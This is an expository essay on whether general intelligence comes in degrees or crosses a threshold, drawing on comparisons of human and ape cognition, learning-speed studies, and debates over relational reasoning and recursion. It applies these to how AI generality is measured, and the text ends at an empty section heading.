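# Is general intelligence a threshold or a continuum? What the human case shows about AI systems

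## What does it mean to say that general intelligence has a threshold?

General intelligence is the ability to do, or learn to do, a wide range of things, and humans are the standard example. Psychologists, anthropologists and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how it varies. Some think it comes in degrees, so that a crow has a little, a chimpanzee has more and a human has much more. Others think a mind or a machine must cross some threshold before it counts as general at all. The dispute matters in practice because people use the human case to judge which AI systems are general and how suddenly others might become so.

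Much of the evidence comes from comparing humans with their nearest living relatives. Humans and chimpanzees share an ancestor that lived several million years ago, and their brains have the same main parts, although the human brain is about three times as large. *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness* (Laland and Seed, 2021), a review of the experimental literature, reports that chimpanzees have tool kits of about 20 types and may use up to five tools to reach one goal. Yet only humans build cities and do mathematics. The difference in what the two species achieve looks out of proportion to the physical differences between them.

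Darwin (1871), in *The Descent of Man*, called the mental gap between humans and other animals "immense". He imagined an ape that could plan a raid on a garden and crack nuts with a stone, but would admit that it could not shape a stone into a tool or solve a mathematical problem. Darwin nevertheless concluded that the difference was "certainly one of degree and not of kind". A difference in kind would mean that humans have an ability other animals lack altogether, rather than more of an ability that both share. He argued that memory, attention, curiosity, imitation and even reason appear in other animals, at least in an early form. He added that every infant grows by small steps into an adult, and that nobody can name the age at which it acquires the power of abstraction.

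Darwin also conceded that some powers, such as abstraction and self-consciousness, might be peculiar to humans. If so, he suggested, they were "incidental results" of other faculties that had advanced very far, mainly through the long use of language. On this view, a power that only humans have could grow out of abilities that many animals share.

Later research has favoured Darwin on the abilities humans share with other animals. Laland and Seed write that, to their knowledge, later work has shown every scientific attempt to isolate what is unique about human cognition to be inflated. This is evidence against many particular claims that humans differ from other animals in kind, but it does not explain why only humans build cities.

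### Generality of performance and generality of learning

"Generality" can mean two things. Generality of performance is the range of tasks a system can already do. Generality of learning is the range of new tasks it can learn, and how little experience it needs to learn them. A phrasebook may cover twenty languages but can't learn another, whereas a newborn child speaks no language but can learn any of them.

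Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, give generality of performance a formula. Let *f*(*t*) be a model's score on task *t*, between 0 and 1, and let *Q* be a probability distribution that gives each task its weight. The model's generality is then its expected score:

*E* = 𝔼[*f*(*t*)], with *t* drawn from *Q*

Suppose there are a hundred tasks of equal weight. A chess engine that scores 1 at chess and 0 at everything else has a generality of 0.01. So does a system that scores 0.01 at all hundred. Dhar and colleagues recognise that an average can hide such differences, so they add a second measure, which rates a model as more general the more tightly its successes cluster along a scale of difficulty. But a specialist whose only successes lie at one level of difficulty would rate very highly on this measure. Both measures also depend on how *Q* is chosen.

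Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, given what its makers built into it and how much experience it had. He argues that developers can reach almost any level of skill at a given task by supplying enough prior knowledge or training data, so a high score is weak evidence of the ability to learn. People overlook this because of how humans acquire skills. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned the game with abilities that are useful for many other things. The same inference fails for a chess program, since its skill may have come from the intelligence of the researchers who wrote it.

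AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, shows that a learning method can be more general than the systems it trains. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how one method was applied to chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. In each game, a neural network started from random play, with no knowledge except the rules. It played against itself, searched ahead from each position, and adjusted its weights to better predict which moves the search would favour and who would win. The method and nearly all of its settings stayed the same from game to game, and it beat a leading program in all three. But the researchers trained a separate instance for each game, so each trained system had learned only one. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on such methods,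 presents their history as progress from narrow intelligence "towards somewhat more general intelligence". That description fits AlphaZero's learning method better than it fits any one of its trained systems.

According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), definitions of generality based on performance risk being so loose that existing systems meet them trivially. Definitions based on learning risk being too narrow. Chollet's own benchmark, for instance, consists of abstract puzzles and may measure aptitude for those puzzles more than general intelligence. Anyone who claims that generality has a threshold therefore has to say which kind they mean, because a system could cross a threshold in one without advancing in the other.

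### Three kinds of threshold

The word "threshold" is just as ambiguous. A *threshold in mechanism* is an abrupt change that comes from a new component or process. For example, no amount of pedaling will move a bicycle until it has a chain.

A *threshold in effect* is an abrupt change in what a system can do, caused by a gradual change in an underlying property. For example, water heated steadily at sea level stays liquid until it reaches about 100 °C, then boils, even though no new ingredient has been added.

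A *drawn line* is a cut-off that people place on a continuous scale for convenience. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, for example, makes it illegal to drive at 51 but not at 49, although 51 is hardly more dangerous. The legislature could have set the limit at 45 instead.

A threshold in mechanism and a threshold in effect can produce the same test results. Suppose researchers give one puzzle to five species, and each species either always fails it or always solves it. The table shows their scores with two invented explanations.

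| Species | Score | Explanation 1: a necessary component | Explanation 2: items held in mind (the puzzle needs six) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | absent | 3 |
| B | 0% | absent | 4 |
| C | 0% | absent | 5 |
| D | 100% | present | 6 |
| E | 100% | present | 7 |

The jump in scores between species C and species D could mean that D has a component C lacks entirely, or that D has slightly more memory. Both explanations predict the same jump, so researchers would have to change the puzzle to decide between them. B and C would solve a version that required remembering only four items if memory were the obstacle, but would still fail if they lacked a component.

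Laland and Seed describe a disagreement of this form. Apes and monkeys often fail to choose the right tool when the choice depends on something they cannot see directly, such as gravity or support. Some researchers think humans are unique mainly because they understand physical causes better. But the tests may also have overloaded the animals' attention or working memory, which holds information while it is in use, and so hidden some of what the animals understand. Every test draws on many abilities at once, so a difference in scores does not show which ability is responsible.

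The comparison between living humans and living chimpanzees is even weaker evidence of a threshold, because a slow and steady increase in intelligence would also leave a wide gap between them once the intermediate species had died out. Darwin thought it impossible to obtain direct evidence of how the minds of the "successive links" had varied. Fossils and stone tools have since filled in part of the record, but nobody can test the intelligence of an extinct species.

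Discussions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for a machine with something like human generality, often use thresholds that people have chosen. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a widely used scheme. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes its definition of generality as the range of tasks on which a system "reaches a target performance threshold". Lowering the target therefore makes the same system count as more general. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) summarizes the scheme's levels: a general system is "Competent" when it matches the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, and "Expert" when it matches the 90th. There is no reason to expect anything inside a machine to change as it passes the 50th percentile.

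Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also object to Morris and colleagues' sorting of systems into just two classes, narrow and general, and propose five levels of generality instead, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). Five levels describe a continuum better than two, but they still need four cut-offs. Regulators may find such cut-offs useful, but observations of apes or early humans cannot show that any of them is in the right place.

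### Narrow optimizers and pretrained models

Discussions of this question in AI usually contrast two sorts of system. One is the narrow optimizer, which engineers build or train to maximise one measure in one domain. Chess engines are the classic case. Silver and colleagues describe the 2016 version of Stockfish, a champion engine, which examined about 70 million positions a second and rated them by features that people had designed by hand, such as pawn structure and king safety. They write that such programs do not carry over to other problems "without significant human effort". Another example is an ad-bidding program, which sets a price to offer for advertising space when somebody opens a web page, to win as many clicks or sales as possible from a fixed budget.

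A pretrained model is one that developers train on a large, varied body of data before people use it for many tasks. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, first learn by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of books, web pages and computer code. People then use the same model to translate, summarise, write programs and answer questions. Similarly, a model that has learned to match pictures with captions can help to search a photo library or sort images into categories that its developers never listed.

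Pretraining also maximises one measure, the accuracy of the prediction, so the two sorts of system differ in the breadth of their domains rather than in their number of goals. Predicting text well takes some command of the many subjects people write about. Learning theory partly supports the idea that breadth helps with new tasks. Dhar and colleagues derive a limit on a model's error that tightens by a factor of roughly √*n* when the model learns from *n* tasks instead of one, which strengthens the guarantee for tasks it has not seen. The guarantee covers only tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks, and whether a new task belongs to that distribution is often the point in dispute.

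By these definitions, each trained AlphaZero system is a narrow optimizer, even though its learning method was not limited to one game. It is harder to judge how general a language model's learning is. The model can perform a wide range of tasks, but Chollet's objection applies, because developers may have achieved that range by training on large amounts of data. Language models can also do some new tasks from instructions or a few examples in their input, with no change to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. How much of this is learning and how much is retrieval from training is an empirical question.

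### The argument from humans to machines

People who reason from human evolution to AI rely on an argument with three steps, though they seldom write all of them out:

1. **Origin:** human generality arose in a certain way. For example, brains grew until the same basic machinery could suddenly do far more.
2. **Resemblance:** AI systems resemble the human case in the respect that mattered. For example, neural networks also gain abilities as they grow, without a change in basic design.
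3. **Line:** narrow AI systems therefore end, and general ones begin, at the corresponding point. For example, a network becomes general once it passes a certain size.

The threshold would be different under other accounts of how human general intelligence arose. If humans gained a new mental component, such as the ability to reason about relations between relations, an AI system would cross the threshold when it acquired the equivalent, whatever its size. Some writers hold instead that humans crossed into universality, the ability to learn or explain anything that can be learned or explained, given enough time and memory.

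Each step can fail separately. The claim about origin fails if no particular change made humans general. Laland and Seed conclude that no single trait unique to humans explains human performance; they attribute it to many unusually strong abilities that reinforce one another. The brain-size version of the claim would also fail if most of the gap between humans and other animals came from knowledge accumulated over generations, because the decisive change would then have been in how people passed on knowledge, not in their brains.

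Even a correct account of how humans became generally intelligent may not apply to AI systems. Human ancestors had to build their culture from almost nothing, whereas language models learn from the written record of that culture. A sudden gain in a model's abilities might therefore reflect what the record contains, in which case it would be weak evidence about how human intelligence became general.

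Even if the claims about origin and resemblance are both right, the conclusion about the line can be wrong, because humans may have taken one of several possible routes to general intelligence. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) describes the field as working from "a sample of one". It therefore keeps a human property as a requirement only if a system without it could not acquire competence in some substantial class of domains. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) stays closer to the human case, defining AGI by comparison with a well-educated adult and testing AI systems for the separate abilities psychologists have catalogued in people. A machine that became general by another route could do badly on such a test.

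A real threshold does not have to fall between narrow optimizers and pretrained models. If size is what matters, a small language model could be on the same side of the threshold as a chess engine.

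## How do humans and other apes compare on the same tests?

To explain how humans became general, we first need to know what living humans can do that other apes can't. Cities and mathematics are a poor guide because they took many people many generations, so psychologists give humans and apes the same small problems and score them the same way. The results seem to conflict. Toddlers and chimpanzees do about equally well on problems with hidden food or simple tools, and toddlers are ahead only on problems that require learning from someone or communicating with them. But when researchers count how many attempts a subject needs to learn a rule, or measure how much it can remember, humans are ahead in almost every comparison.

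### The 2007 test battery

In 2007 Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues published results from 16 tasks now known as the Primate Cognition Test Battery. They tested 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children, a very large sample for ape research. The children were two and a half years old, so they could follow a simple game but had not yet gone to school or learned to read. A human experimenter ran the tasks, and in most of them the subject had to find or reach a reward.

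| Domain | Ability | What the subject had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Space | Find a reward after the experimenter hid it, moved it out of sight, or swapped or rotated the hiding places |
| Physical | Quantity | Choose the larger of two amounts, sometimes after the experimenter added to them |
| Physical | Causality | Work out from a noise or a bulge where the reward was; pull in a reward with a stick; choose a tool that would work |
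| Social | Social learning | Solve a problem after watching somebody demonstrate the solution |
| Social | Communication | Use a person's pointing or gaze to find a reward; gesture to a person to get one |
| Social | Theory of mind (understanding other minds) | Follow a person's gaze; work out what a person was trying and failing to do |

On the physical tasks, children and chimpanzees each averaged about 68% correct and orangutans about 59%. On the social tasks, children averaged about 74%, and both ape species scored roughly half that. The gap was widest in social learning, where most children copied the demonstrated solution, while most apes ignored it and tried their own. Chimpanzees did better than children at pulling in a reward with a stick.

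Herrmann and Tomasello's team used these scores to choose between two explanations of human intelligence. If humans have more general intelligence than other apes, children should outperform the other apes on both physical and social tasks. But if humans have a special talent for learning from other people, children should be ahead on social tasks first, and on physical tasks only after years of learning what their elders know. The scores fitted the second explanation, which the team called the cultural intelligence hypothesis.

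In smaller studies, toddlers and apes also perform similarly on physical problems. Barth and Call (2006), in *Tracking the displacement of objects*, gave 24 great apes and 24 children aged 30 months six tasks that required keeping track of an object under one of three cups. The two groups did about equally well on every task except the one in which the experimenter moved the cups around, where the apes did better. Karg, Schmelz and colleagues (2014) found in *All Great Ape Species and Two-and-a-Half-Year-Old Children Discriminate Appearance From Reality* that both apes and toddlers also understand that a thing may not be what it looks like.

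Other experiments support the difference in copying. In *Processes of social learning in the tool use of chimpanzees* (1993), two-year-old children and chimpanzees watched a person use a rake-like tool to reach an object. One group saw one method and another group saw a different one. The children used the method they had seen, whereas the chimpanzees behaved the same whichever method they had watched. The chimpanzees still did better than those that had seen no demonstration, so they had apparently learned that the tool was useful without copying how the person held or moved it. *Two-year-old children copy more reliably and more often than nonhuman great apes* (Tennie, Greve and colleagues, 2010) also found that children copied more than other apes in a later set of tasks.

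The claim that humans have no general advantage at this age is harder to establish, because a test can miss a real difference. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* describes the same tests with olive baboons and long-tailed macaques. The monkeys' results were largely similar to the apes', although they should have been worse on every test if larger brains improved cognition across the board. Apes may not be much more intelligent than monkeys, or the battery may be too coarse to detect the difference. Experiments on learning favour the second explanation, because apes usually learn faster than monkeys.

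### Learning speed and memory

Many of these experiments use very simple rules. In an oddity task, an animal sees three objects on a board, two alike and one different, and finds food by tipping over the odd one. Since the objects are arbitrary blocks, no species has an obvious advantage from its way of life. Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, collected results of this sort to argue that humans differ from other primates in general processing power rather than in any special ability. Their figures for oddity are:

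| Learners | Trials needed to reach 90% correct |
|---|---|
| Cats and raccoons | still at chance after 4,800 |
| Monkeys | 3,508 |
| Chimpanzees | 2,208 |
| Children aged 3 to 5 | 203 |
| Children aged 6 | 96 |

The ranking of the species is more reliable than the ratios between them. Cantlon and Piantadosi write that the younger children needed "one fifth" of the trials that chimpanzees needed, but the table gives 203 trials for the children and 2,208 for the chimpanzees, which is about an eleventh. Either the fraction is a mistake or it comes from a comparison with other chimpanzees, in which case the gap is about half as wide as the table shows. The figure for chimpanzees also depends on the procedure. Thomas and Frost (1983) cite results from a variant in which the objects also differ in irrelevant ways. It sounds harder, yet apes learned it in 530 to 640 trials and monkeys in 940 to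 2,060. Apes still needed fewer trials than monkeys, but apes in one laboratory can need a quarter as many trials as apes in another.

The children's figures are doubtful too. *Children's Performance on “Animal Tests” of Oddity* (Overman, Bachevalier and colleagues, 1996) tested children with a wordless procedure developed for monkeys. Children between 16 and 74 months old did worse than children between 81 and 102 months, who did as well as adults. When an experimenter explained the rule in words, the children who had struggled mastered it quickly. A child who hears the rule has not learned it the way a chimpanzee has to, so any study that gives children even a hint of instruction will overstate how fast they learn.

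More elaborate tasks show differences in how animals learn as well as how fast. In a learning-set task, an animal chooses between two objects, such as a cylinder and a cube, until it learns which one hides food. It then gets a series of new pairs, and an animal that grasps the structure of the task needs fewer attempts with each new pair. A meta-analysis that Cantlon and Piantadosi cite found that apes improved faster than Old World monkeys, which did better than prosimians, the group that includes lemurs. Humans, including young children, need a small fraction of the trials apes need.

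In reversal learning, the experimenter moves the food to the cube once the animal reliably picks the cylinder. Apes tend to learn a rule, such as "if the choice stops yielding food, switch", which makes every later reversal easy. Prosimians tend to learn each reversal as a new problem. Lemurs, for example, pick up learning sets quickly but reversals slowly. Lack of interest in the food could not easily explain this pattern, since the same animals do well enough on the simpler task.

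One of the widest gaps between humans and other animals is in memory for sequences. In 2017, Stefano Ghirlanda, Johan Lind and Magnus Enquist combined 108 experiments on 14 species. According to Cantlon and Piantadosi, rats needed thousands of trials to tell two three-item sequences apart with better than 50% accuracy, while humans came close to 100% within 10 trials. In another experiment, macaques took 400 trials to reach 90%, and humans took 30. Ghirlanda and colleagues asked in their title whether this was "a divide between humans and other animals", while Cantlon and Piantadosi read the same figures as points on one scale. We cannot tell from these figures alone whether the other species lack the ability or have less of it.

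The gap is much smaller in one well-known test of chimpanzees' memory. Numerals from 1 to 9 flash on a touchscreen, and the subject must press the places where they appeared, in numerical order. With six numerals, chimpanzees got 65% right and humans 80%, and with five the chimpanzees were generally within the human range. But the chimpanzees had practised for a year in four 50-trial sessions a week, or roughly 10,000 trials. Cantlon and Piantadosi mention no such training for the humans. So chimpanzees can come close to humans on a narrow memory task after extensive practice.

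On most other memory tests the gap is larger. Humans can learn more than 2,500 pictures in about five hours, whereas baboons in a comparable experiment took three to five years to learn 3,500 to 5,000. When baboons had to tap locations in the order they had appeared, they consistently beat chance only with three or four locations, whereas humans managed six. Language is unlikely to explain that difference, because people can't easily put a series of locations into words. When subjects had to turn over cards to find matching pairs, chimpanzees and macaques struggled to keep track of even four cards, while humans could manage twelve.

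### Generality of performance or of learning?

The two bodies of evidence look less contradictory if each measures generality in one of its two senses. The 2007 battery gave each subject a few attempts at each of many problems, so it mostly measured what children and apes could already do. Oddity tasks and learning sets measure how much experience a subject needs to master something new. A toddler might have the same skills as a chimpanzee and still learn new ones much faster.

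Apes may do worse than humans at social learning because they learn more slowly in general. Copying a demonstration means learning from one or two examples, at a pace that somebody else sets. Cantlon and Piantadosi argue that this makes it more demanding than learning alone, so a slower learner should fall behind. They cite an experiment with puzzle boxes in which some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned one-stage and two-stage solutions by watching, but only children aged three to four learned the three-stage solution. If apes could not learn socially at all, they should have failed at the one-stage and two-stage solutions too.

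On this reading, what Herrmann and Tomasello's team interpreted as a social talent could result from faster learning. The rake experiment is harder to explain this way. Chimpanzees improved after watching but did not pick up the method, even though it was no more complicated than the lesson they did learn. To decide between the explanations, researchers would need to give children and apes social and solitary versions of the same problem, with the same amount to remember in each. Cantlon and Piantadosi note that researchers rarely compare species in this way.

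### Differences between individual apes

Comparisons of species usually give each species a single score, which hides differences between individuals. In work published in 2026, Manuel Bohn and his team gave six cognitive tests to 48 bonobos, chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans over a year and a half, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Like Humans, Great Apes Think Differently From Each Other*. Individuals differed substantially, even within a species, and on most tasks those that did well at the start still did well at the end. An ape's social group, sex, experience of research and upbringing all strongly predicted its scores. The work extends *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities* (Bohn, Eckert and colleagues, 2023), which used five tasks.

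Bohn's team also looked at which abilities go together. People who do well on one test of a given kind tend to do well on others of that kind, so psychologists group human abilities into clusters. The team expected something similar in apes but did not find it. Most of the non-social tasks, such as reasoning, correlated with one another, but the tasks that relied on social cues did not, so an ape that was good at following a person's attention was no more likely than others to understand a communicative signal.

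This matters for the 2007 battery, which grouped its tasks into physical and social. If the social tasks draw on several unrelated abilities in apes, their average social score does not measure one ability that apes have less of. The most secure findings are then the differences on individual tasks, such as copying. But the evidence that the abilities are unrelated is thin, because 48 animals is a small sample for estimating correlations and unreliable tests can hide real correlations. Bohn himself says that researchers have no tools built specifically to measure the different aspects of ape cognition.

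A larger pool of data may help. *EVApeCognition* (Sánchez-Amaro, Ebel van Wijk and colleagues, 2026) combines 262 datasets from 150 publications in one public collection. The publications date from 2004 to 2021, and all the studies took place at a single research centre at Leipzig Zoo. Because 78 of the 81 apes took part in more than one study, researchers can follow the same animal across many tasks and years, which single experiments almost never allow.

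The collection also shows how narrow the base of this research is: 81 animals in one zoo account for 150 publications, and they learned about experiments along the way. The team left out unpublished studies, so any preference journals have for striking results would carry over into the dataset. It also left out data from human participants, so the collection can show how apes vary but not, by itself, how far they are from humans.

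### Are the comparisons fair?

The most common complaint about these experiments is that they favour children. The children have grown up in families who talk to them and show them things, while many captive apes have spent their lives in enclosures with other apes. Bohn's results confirm that upbringing matters, and apes that grow up closely with humans imitate better than others. Captivity doesn't explain all the variation among apes, though. *Reliable long-term individual variation in wild chimpanzee technological efficiency* used 25 years of video from Bossou in Guinea and found lasting differences in how efficiently wild chimpanzees crack nuts.

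The choice of species also matters. Herrmann, Hare and colleagues (2010) found in *Differences in the Cognitive Skills of Bonobos and Chimpanzees* that bonobos were better at problems about other minds and social causes, while chimpanzees were better at tools and physical causes. The 2007 battery did not include bonobos, which are as closely related to humans as chimpanzees are. Testing bonobos instead of chimpanzees might have shown a smaller social gap between humans and their nearest relatives.

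Social tasks have a further problem, because the person who demonstrates, points or looks belongs to the child's species and not the ape's. The nearest equivalent would be to ask toddlers to learn from a chimpanzee. This mismatch could explain part of the social gap, but probably not all of it, since primates that get a lot of direct teaching from humans still do not reach the level of a human child, according to Cantlon and Piantadosi.

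Nearly all of these biases would lower the apes' scores, so if anything they make the apes' equality on physical tasks more credible. They leave the size of the social gap uncertain, but not its direction. They distort counts of trials the most, because a full or bored ape makes errors unrelated to what it can learn, and each error adds to its total. Thomas (1980), in *Evolution of Intelligence*, argued that comparing species by how much or how fast they learn always confuses intelligence with other abilities. He preferred to ask which kinds of problem a species could solve at all.

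Thomas's objection is a good reason to distrust any claim that humans learn eleven times as fast as chimpanzees, but a weaker reason to doubt that they learn faster. Apes outpace monkeys on most of the same tasks without help from language or school, and humans lead in several kinds of memory as well as in rule learning. To explain this pattern, poor motivation would have to affect all of these tests in roughly the same order of species. Apes in Leipzig take part only when they choose to, which should also exclude the least interested animals.

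Tests can be unfair to humans too. Overman and colleagues suggest that the younger children struggled with the wordless task because the ability to analyse relations between objects develops slowly. Yet the same children could use the rule once they heard it in words. In any species, failing one version of a test is weak evidence that an ability is missing.

None of these adjustments accounts for age. The chimpanzees in the 2007 battery included adults, while the children were toddlers. Cantlon and Piantadosi cite a claim that an ape can do anything a child can do until the child is about three. An adult human would easily pass every physical task in the battery, so the human advantage on such problems must emerge between toddlerhood and adulthood. During those years the brain matures, but children also hear millions of words and spend much of the day learning from other people. Comparing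 toddlers with apes cannot show which of these changes produces the advantage.

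## Do humans have a mental ability that no other animal has?

Adult humans may be so far ahead of apes because apes lack some component of the human mind. If so, humans crossed a threshold to general intelligence by gaining a new mental mechanism. Researchers have proposed many such components, and two have especially detailed arguments behind them. One is the ability to reason about relations between relations. The other is recursion, which means applying an operation to its own output, as when a speaker puts one sentence inside another. Animals have done better in tests of both abilities than the proposals seemed to allow, but researchers disagree about whether the animals solved the problems the way humans do.

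### Relations between relations

Preschool children understand that a bird goes with its nest as a dog goes with its doghouse, even though a bird looks nothing like a dog and a nest looks nothing like a doghouse. In *Darwin's mistake*, Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) argue that only humans can systematically compare relations between things that don't resemble each other. Other animals notice relations too, and a monkey may know which members of its group outrank which. But on their account, animals track relations through what they can observe, such as who gave way to whom, whereas humans can think about the roles in a relation separately from whoever fills them.

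Penn and his co-authors compare minds with what computer scientists call a physical symbol system. Such a system stores separate symbols, combines them into larger structures, and changes those structures by rules that depend only on their form. To represent "John loves Mary", it needs symbols for John and Mary and a relation, *loves*, with one place for the lover and one for the loved. Swapping the names gives a different thought made from the same parts. From "A is taller than B" and "B is taller than C", the rules can derive "A is taller than C", whatever A, B and C are. Penn and his co-authors concede that human minds only approximate such a system, but they think other animals' minds do so much less closely, and in some respects not at all.

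It is not obvious whether the difference between human and animal minds is one of kind. The abstract of *Darwin's mistake* (Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli, 2008) describes a "significant discontinuity in the degree" to which humans and other animals approximate a symbol system. In *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, a reply in the same journal issue, Wasserman (2008) asked whether the difference could be both a discontinuity and a matter of degree. Penn and colleagues answered that by "discontinuity" they meant a gap between the species alive today. If every organism that ever lived were still alive, they wrote, there would be no gap to speak of. Gradual change could also have produced that gap, so this version of the claim does not require a threshold in mechanism.

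Penn and colleagues also make a stronger suggestion, drawing on LISA, a computer model of how a brain might handle roles. In LISA, groups of brain cells that fire at the same moment tie a role to whatever currently fills it, so "lover" can attach to John now and to Mary a second later. Many species use synchronised firing for other purposes, and Penn and colleagues suggest that only human ancestors came to use it for roles. They call this a plausible possibility that needs much more evidence. They also argued in 2008 that conventional neural networks handle perceptual tasks well but would need a fundamental change in design to handle roles. Researchers can now test that claim on large language models.

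### One trial of the matching task

The relational match-to-sample task is a standard test in this field. An experimenter shows an animal a sample pair, AA, such as two identical cups. The animal then chooses between BB, such as two identical shoes, and CD, such as a padlock and a ball, and earns a reward for choosing BB. Neither new pair contains a cup, so the animal can't succeed by looking for an object it has just seen. A person would reason that the cups match each other, the shoes match each other, and the padlock and ball don't. On other trials, the sample is a pair of different objects, EF, and the right choice is GH rather than JJ.

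Several species pass this test, but Penn and colleagues argue that passing proves little because there is a shortcut. An animal could judge how much variety each display contains and choose the one that is closest to the sample. Wasserman's research group measured variety with entropy, a quantity from information theory:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of the items in a display that belong to type *i*. AA and BB each contain a single type with a share of 1, and log₂ 1 = 0, so their entropy is 0. CD contains two types, each with a share of ½, so its entropy is 1. An animal that prefers the display whose entropy is closest to AA's will choose BB, even if it has no idea of sameness as a relation.

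If animals use this shortcut, they should find large displays easier. Sixteen different icons have an entropy of 4, which is easier to tell from 0 than the entropy of 1 that two different icons have. In 2001 Joël Fagot and colleagues trained two baboons and two people on displays of 16 icons, and both species learned the task. When the researchers cut the sample to two icons, the people were hardly affected. The baboons did as well as before when the icons were the same but fell to chance when they were different, as expected if they were using the shortcut. Pigeons also find it much easier to tell "same" from "different" with 16 items than with two. Most people, by contrast, distinguish sharply between no variety and any variety.

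The strongest evidence that an animal can reason by analogy comes from Sarah, a chimpanzee who completed analogies between geometric shapes in a 1981 study. Later tests showed that she was counting how many features changed. She treated a pair of shapes that differed in colour and shape as equivalent to a pair that differed in size and filling, because each pair involved two changes, though a human would see the pairs as different. She also judged whether a padlock and key go together in the same way as a tin can and can opener. Penn and colleagues point out that nobody has replicated this result and that Sarah already knew the objects well.

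Other chimpanzees have passed the matching task with only two items in each display. In a 1997 experiment, four chimpanzees that had learned tokens for "same" and "different" or for numbers succeeded, and a fifth without such training failed. In a commentary on the 2008 article, Dedre Gentner and Stella Christie concluded that symbols help apes think about relations, as they help children. Penn and colleagues replied that the training might only have made the chimpanzees more sensitive to small differences in entropy. Three orangutans and a gorilla passed a version of the task with no symbol training, so symbols don't seem to be essential. Cantlon and Piantadosi report that some corvids, the bird family that includes crows, have also passed a version.

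The entropy shortcut explains the baboons' errors well, but the evidence that apes use it is weaker. With two items, entropy is still 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, so a sensitive enough animal could always pass by detecting the difference in entropy, and success on the task can't show relational reasoning. For the same reason, the task can't show that apes lack relational reasoning. Evidence for that has to come from problems the shortcut can't solve.

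### Missing experience or missing symbols?

Even if other animals fail on harder problems, their upbringing might be the reason. Wasserman points out that a newborn human, like a newly hatched pigeon, cannot speak, moves clumsily and shows no sign of reasoning about higher-order relations. Nobody knows which experiences lead a child from that state to adult reasoning. He argues that if pigeons never have those experiences, we cannot tell from their failures what they could learn to do.

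Louis Herman and colleagues trained a dolphin, Akeakamai, to follow instructions made up of gestures. In one type of instruction, the trainer signed two objects and then a relation, and the dolphin had to carry the second object to the first. She had to use the order of the signs, regardless of what the objects looked like, to work out which one to move. When the trainer later used longer instructions of four or five gestures, Akeakamai followed them correctly on the first trial. Herman's team credited her years of varied and demanding experience. This is one of the stronger cases against Penn and colleagues, who accept that trained animals are sensitive to the order of symbols but describe that sensitivity as rudimentary. However, the evidence comes from one dolphin and a system of signs her trainers designed.

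Gary Lupyan, another commentator, agreed that animals do not reason with roles as humans do, but doubted that humans are born with the ability. He thought it might come from external symbols, especially words, that people learn from others. Adults often miss an analogy unless it is pointed out to them. Children of four or five find it easier to match sets of objects by relative size if they have heard the objects called "daddy, mommy and baby". One patient with a brain injury had great difficulty naming things and performed like a young child on relational tasks, but improved when researchers gave him labels for the objects. On this view, humans may begin with better memory, imitation and attention than apes, and symbols widen that gap until it looks like a difference of kind rather than degree.

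Penn and colleagues had tried to rule this out. They wrote that some people who have lost nearly all their grammar still reason almost normally about causes and other people's thoughts, while some patients with dementia lose the ability to combine relations but keep largely normal language. These cases show that an adult can reason about relations without using language at the time. But the patients had spoken for decades before they fell ill, so the cases can't show whether someone could acquire the ability without language.

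Deaf children whose parents do not sign provide a better test, because they grow up without a conventional language and invent their own gestures. Gentner and her colleagues compared such children in Turkey with hearing children chosen because they performed similarly on a simpler spatial task. The deaf children did substantially worse at matching positions in one set of shelves to positions in another. This favours Lupyan's view, although children without a shared language also miss much of the conversation and teaching that other children get.

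### Recursion and the single mutation

Linguists have a different candidate for the missing component. In 2002 Marc Hauser, Noam Chomsky and Tecumseh Fitch divided the human capacity for language into two parts. The broad part includes everything people use to speak and understand, such as hearing, control of the voice, and concepts. They argued that most or all of it has counterparts in other animals. The narrow part may contain only recursion. In their example, as Cantlon and Piantadosi report it, a speaker can place a sentence such as "It is raining" inside another to make "Mary thinks that it is raining". The speaker could then put that sentence inside a third, and so on without limit.

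In practice the limit comes quickly. Most people cannot follow "The senator the chef the mouse saw attacked laughed", which has only two levels of nesting, and some languages may not place sentences inside sentences at all. Chomsky and others have therefore moved to a more basic notion of recursion: an operation, usually called Merge, that joins two elements into a new unit and can then use that unit as an element. It is at work in a sentence of only three words, "Wendy ate marshmallows":

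1. Join "ate" and "marshmallows" to make {ate, marshmallows}.
2. Join "Wendy" to that unit to make {Wendy, {ate, marshmallows}}.

The second step is recursive because one of its inputs is the output of the first. Three more joins, with "that", "thinks" and "Mary", produce "Mary thinks that Wendy ate marshmallows". The meaning depends on how the words are grouped as well as on their order. In "old men and women", for example, the women are old if "men and women" is grouped first, but may be any age if "old men" is.

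Robert Berwick and Chomsky proposed that a single mutation gave humans this operation. The idea is attractive because the operation doesn't seem to have a halfway version. A mind either can use a joined unit in the next join or it can't. A small genetic change could then have made an unlimited number of sentences possible. Of the proposals about human uniqueness, this one comes closest to a pure threshold in mechanism.

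Critics reply that Merge alone explains too little. Cantlon and Piantadosi note that it doesn't account for many properties of language, some of which could have evolved gradually because even partial versions would have been useful. Penn and colleagues object that humans also stand out in nonlinguistic abilities, such as explaining events by causes they can't see. They doubt that nested sentences would have helped a creature without nested thoughts, so they think relational reasoning evolved before language or together with it.

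### Nested brackets

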